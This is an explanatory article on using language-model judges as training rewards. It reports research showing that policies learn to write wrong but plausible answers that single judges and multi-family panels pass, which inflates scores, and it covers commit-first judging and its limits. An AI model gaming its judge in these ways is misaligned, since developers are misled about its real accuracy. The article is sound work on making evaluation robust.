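Zhou's policy ended with a gap of 74 points. By then, the judge's pass rate was only 6 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. These figures imply that the judge passed about 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers that passed would have raised accuracy from 20% to about 21%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement the verifier gain.

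Zhou found large gaps at every model size, here measured on 128 slightly easier test questions:

| Parameters | Accuracy after training | Judge's pass rate | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| 4 billion | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
| 8 billion | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| 14 billion | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

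The largest model had the smallest gap mainly because it gave more right answers. Its judge was still lenient, and its gap was closer to its maximum than the smallest model's gap was to its own.

The policy's accuracy was low because Zhou switched off its reasoning and asked for a short, structured answer. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the same questions, so the gap could not have exceeded 7 points. The 74-point gap therefore comes partly from the set-up. In practice, the danger is in problems that a policy usually gets wrong even when it reasons.

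Zhou tested such problems without any training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, with reasoning allowed, and then judged them. Choosing the program it rated highest instead of a random one raised the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

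*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a rule for predicting how the policy's accuracy changes in training from Youden's J, the judge's pass rate on right answers minus its pass rate on wrong ones. Accuracy should rise if J is even slightly positive, drift if it is zero and fall if it is negative. Zhou's judge still had a J of 0.06 after training, yet accuracy had not risen.

Two rounds may have been too few for such a weak signal to matter. But the rule also treats all wrong answers alike, whereas Zhou's policy learned to write wrong answers that pass. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards and conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker that wrongly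 passed any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 86% to below 1%.

Whether a policy finds such a weakness can depend on chance. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and audited 256 test questions in each of five runs. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such inflation, so a developer who trained only once could have concluded that the method was safe. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case in which 5 of 10 runs against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

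In the three inflated Gemma runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. With Qwen, the successful wrong answers became shorter, so a developer who watched for only one of these changes would have missed the other.

### Judges from other model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that, when answers were not optimized against the judge, judges from a different model family improved accuracy more than models that judged their own answers. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the policy's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

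Zhou asked whether the advantage survives training. Judges that had played no part in the training scored the Qwen policy's answers from before and after it. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after, while Gemma 3 passed 76% and 92%. The judges had not changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, passed 77% of the wrong answers from after training.

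Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, the panel passed 65% of wrong answers on average across three runs. In one run it passed 55%, and it would still have passed 47% if the judges' errors had been independent. Most of its failure therefore came from each judge's leniency, which the effective number of independent judges does not measure.

Correlated errors mattered more for the programming problems. Before any optimization, a panel of two Qwen models and Gemma unanimously passed 16% of wrong programs, about 2.4 times as many as it would have if the judges' errors had been independent. The individual judges were stricter on these problems, so a panel with independent errors would have caught most of the mistakes.

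Training against a judge or panel from other families gave these results:

- With Llama as the judge, the final gap was still about 40 points.
- With the three-family panel as the judge, the share of wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%.
- The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was not on the panel, also passed more of that policy's wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

Before training, the panel was stricter than a single Qwen judge, which passed about 65% of wrong answers. By the end of training, the panel passed more wrong answers than the single judge had at the start. Zhou attributes this to every judge rewarding plausibility, which lets a policy satisfy all of them by becoming more plausible. If training gives a wrong answer a 95% chance of passing each of three judges, and their remaining errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of passing all three. At 99%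 each, the chance is 97%.

Zhou proves that no rule for combining verdicts can prevent this if the policy can push every judge's chance of passing an answer towards 100%, and if an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. The proof does not show that a policy can always push every judge that far, and doing so would be harder if the judges had conflicting preferences.

### Committing to an answer before judging

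In Zhou's remedy, called commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the answer it is grading (the candidate). The candidate passes only if the two answers match.

| What the judge does | Candidate visible | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the answer, then gives a score | Yes | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer first and passes only a match | Yes | 1.2% |
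| Solves the question alone and passes only a match | No | 1.0–1.2% |

It mattered that the judge's own answer did not depend on the candidate, but hiding the candidate made little further difference. Llama also improved greatly, with its false-positive rate falling to 3.5%.

Commit-first judging fixes the judge's answer early and replaces its overall score with a matching rule. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Testing a judge that commits to an answer but then gives an ordinary score would help separate their effects.

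The matching rule explains why the false-positive rate is so low. To pass a wrong answer, the judge must have made the same mistake, so its own answer must also be wrong. This gives a limit:

false-positive rate ≤ judge's error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong

The judge solved 93% of the questions, so if its errors were unrelated to the policy's, it would pass at most 7% of the policy's wrong answers. The expected rate is lower still, because two wrong answers often differ. The recomputing judge passed about ten times the 7% limit, which is strong evidence that seeing the candidate answer had influenced it.

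A second limit holds even if the errors are related, because every wrong answer that passes is also a question that the judge got wrong:

share of all answers that are wrong but pass ≤ judge's error rate on all questions

The gap cannot exceed this share, so a judge that errs on 7% of questions limits it to 7 points. But if the policy also erred on 7% of questions and always gave the same wrong answers as the judge, the judge would miss every one of the policy's mistakes, a false-positive rate of 100%.

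Zhou then had the judge answer each question without seeing the candidate answer, and used the judge's answers as the reward. Across three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. Under ordinary scoring, the false-positive rate on the same 128 test questions had risen from 65% to 89%. Accuracy again stayed flat, so the change prevented inflated scores but did not improve the policy.

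The reward also worked with Gemma as the policy and a Qwen judge, where all three runs avoided inflation. This could be luck, because two of the five earlier Gemma runs had avoided inflation without the remedy, and at that rate three clean runs would occur about 6% of the time. A comparison in which the same Qwen judge graded identical answers with and without solving the questions first is more convincing. It passed 62% to 64% of the wrong answers from the inflated runs when it didn't solve the questions first, and at most 1% when it did.

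However, the Qwen judge had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens when solving, while the scoring judge could write only 256. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. Giving both judges the same allowance would test this.

The test with the candidate hidden covered all 1,319 questions, but the test with the candidate in view covered only 128, where a false-positive rate of 1.2% amounts to one or two answers. Zhou is the only author, so replication by others matters more than usual.

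*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a small follow-up and surveys current practice. None of the 24 relevant default judge configurations in popular evaluation software used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, the approach that passed 71.9% of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

### Tasks the judge cannot solve

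Commit-first judging depends on the judge's ability to do the task. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already used a judge's own answers as references. Across 11 models, this made a model's success at answering questions a much better predictor of its success at judging them. The method therefore makes strong solvers reliable judges, but it prevents weak solvers from compensating by recognizing good work they couldn't produce.

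Zhou's programming experiment shows both sides of this. These are the gaps after choosing the best of 16 programs:

| Judge's parameters | Ordinary scoring | Commit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| 8 billion | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

The smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to them made its choices slightly worse. The larger judge improved, but a substantial gap remained. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so the judge could not check for an exact match, and the earlier limits do not strictly apply.

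Gozel found the same dependence on ability with Claude models from Anthropic. A search wrote 96 programs per run, repeatedly building on those that scored best on a mixture of visible tests and the judge's verdict. Gozel counted programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests, in two runs per method:

| Task | Ordinary scoring | Commit first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
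| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged the separate intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, identified the line responsible and praised it. Having the judge commit to its own solution first removed the problem because that solution was correct.

On the duration task, the judge's solution accepted some malformed text. One commit-first run ended with programs that passed two thirds of the hidden checks, the same score as the judge's solution, while the search's own measure of quality was 0.99. The judge solved each task only once and compared every program with that solution, so the search could optimize toward the same mistake throughout.

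A developer can check for this problem with little effort by having a judge solve some tasks with known answers before relying on it. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, which suggests that its success there was partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and under ordinary scoring it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. Neither model solved the duration task. The experiment used only four small tasks, two of which showed no problem under any method, so it demonstrates that commit-first judging can fail but does not estimate how often. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

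### Shared mistakes and open-ended answers

A judge can work independently and still repeat the policy's mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. When a model that had answered wrongly solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Checking a solution to an equation by substitution is easier than solving the equation, but checking an answer about a scan may require the same judgement as answering the original question.

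Jin and colleagues had more success when the model turned the disagreement between two possible answers into a narrow visual question, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A fresh copy of the model then examined the image without seeing either answer. Their full method accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best alternative that kept the judge independent of the candidate.

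Shared mistakes may also have been unusually rare in Zhou's experiment, because the policy answered without reasoning while the judge could work through the question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a mathematics benchmark, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. If Zhou's policy had also reasoned, it would have made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them might have matched the judge's.

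Training can create shared mistakes too. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a model trained on its own majority votes over one large set of problems. Its accuracy first rose about as fast as when it trained on true answers, but began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. Eventually the model gave almost the same final answer to every question. A commit-first judge that shares the policy's weights could drift in the same way, and two rounds of training are too few to rule this out.

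Open-ended work presents a different obstacle because two good essays need not resemble each other. A judge that wrote its own essay would have no simple way to tell a mistake from a legitimate difference. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to grading criteria or executable tests instead, but leaves this to future work. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training two AIs to argue against each other to convince a judge can reduce the gaming of AI judges on tasks without an automatic check. The judge still sees a persuasive case for the candidate, but it also sees the arguments of an opponent with a reason to point out the errors.
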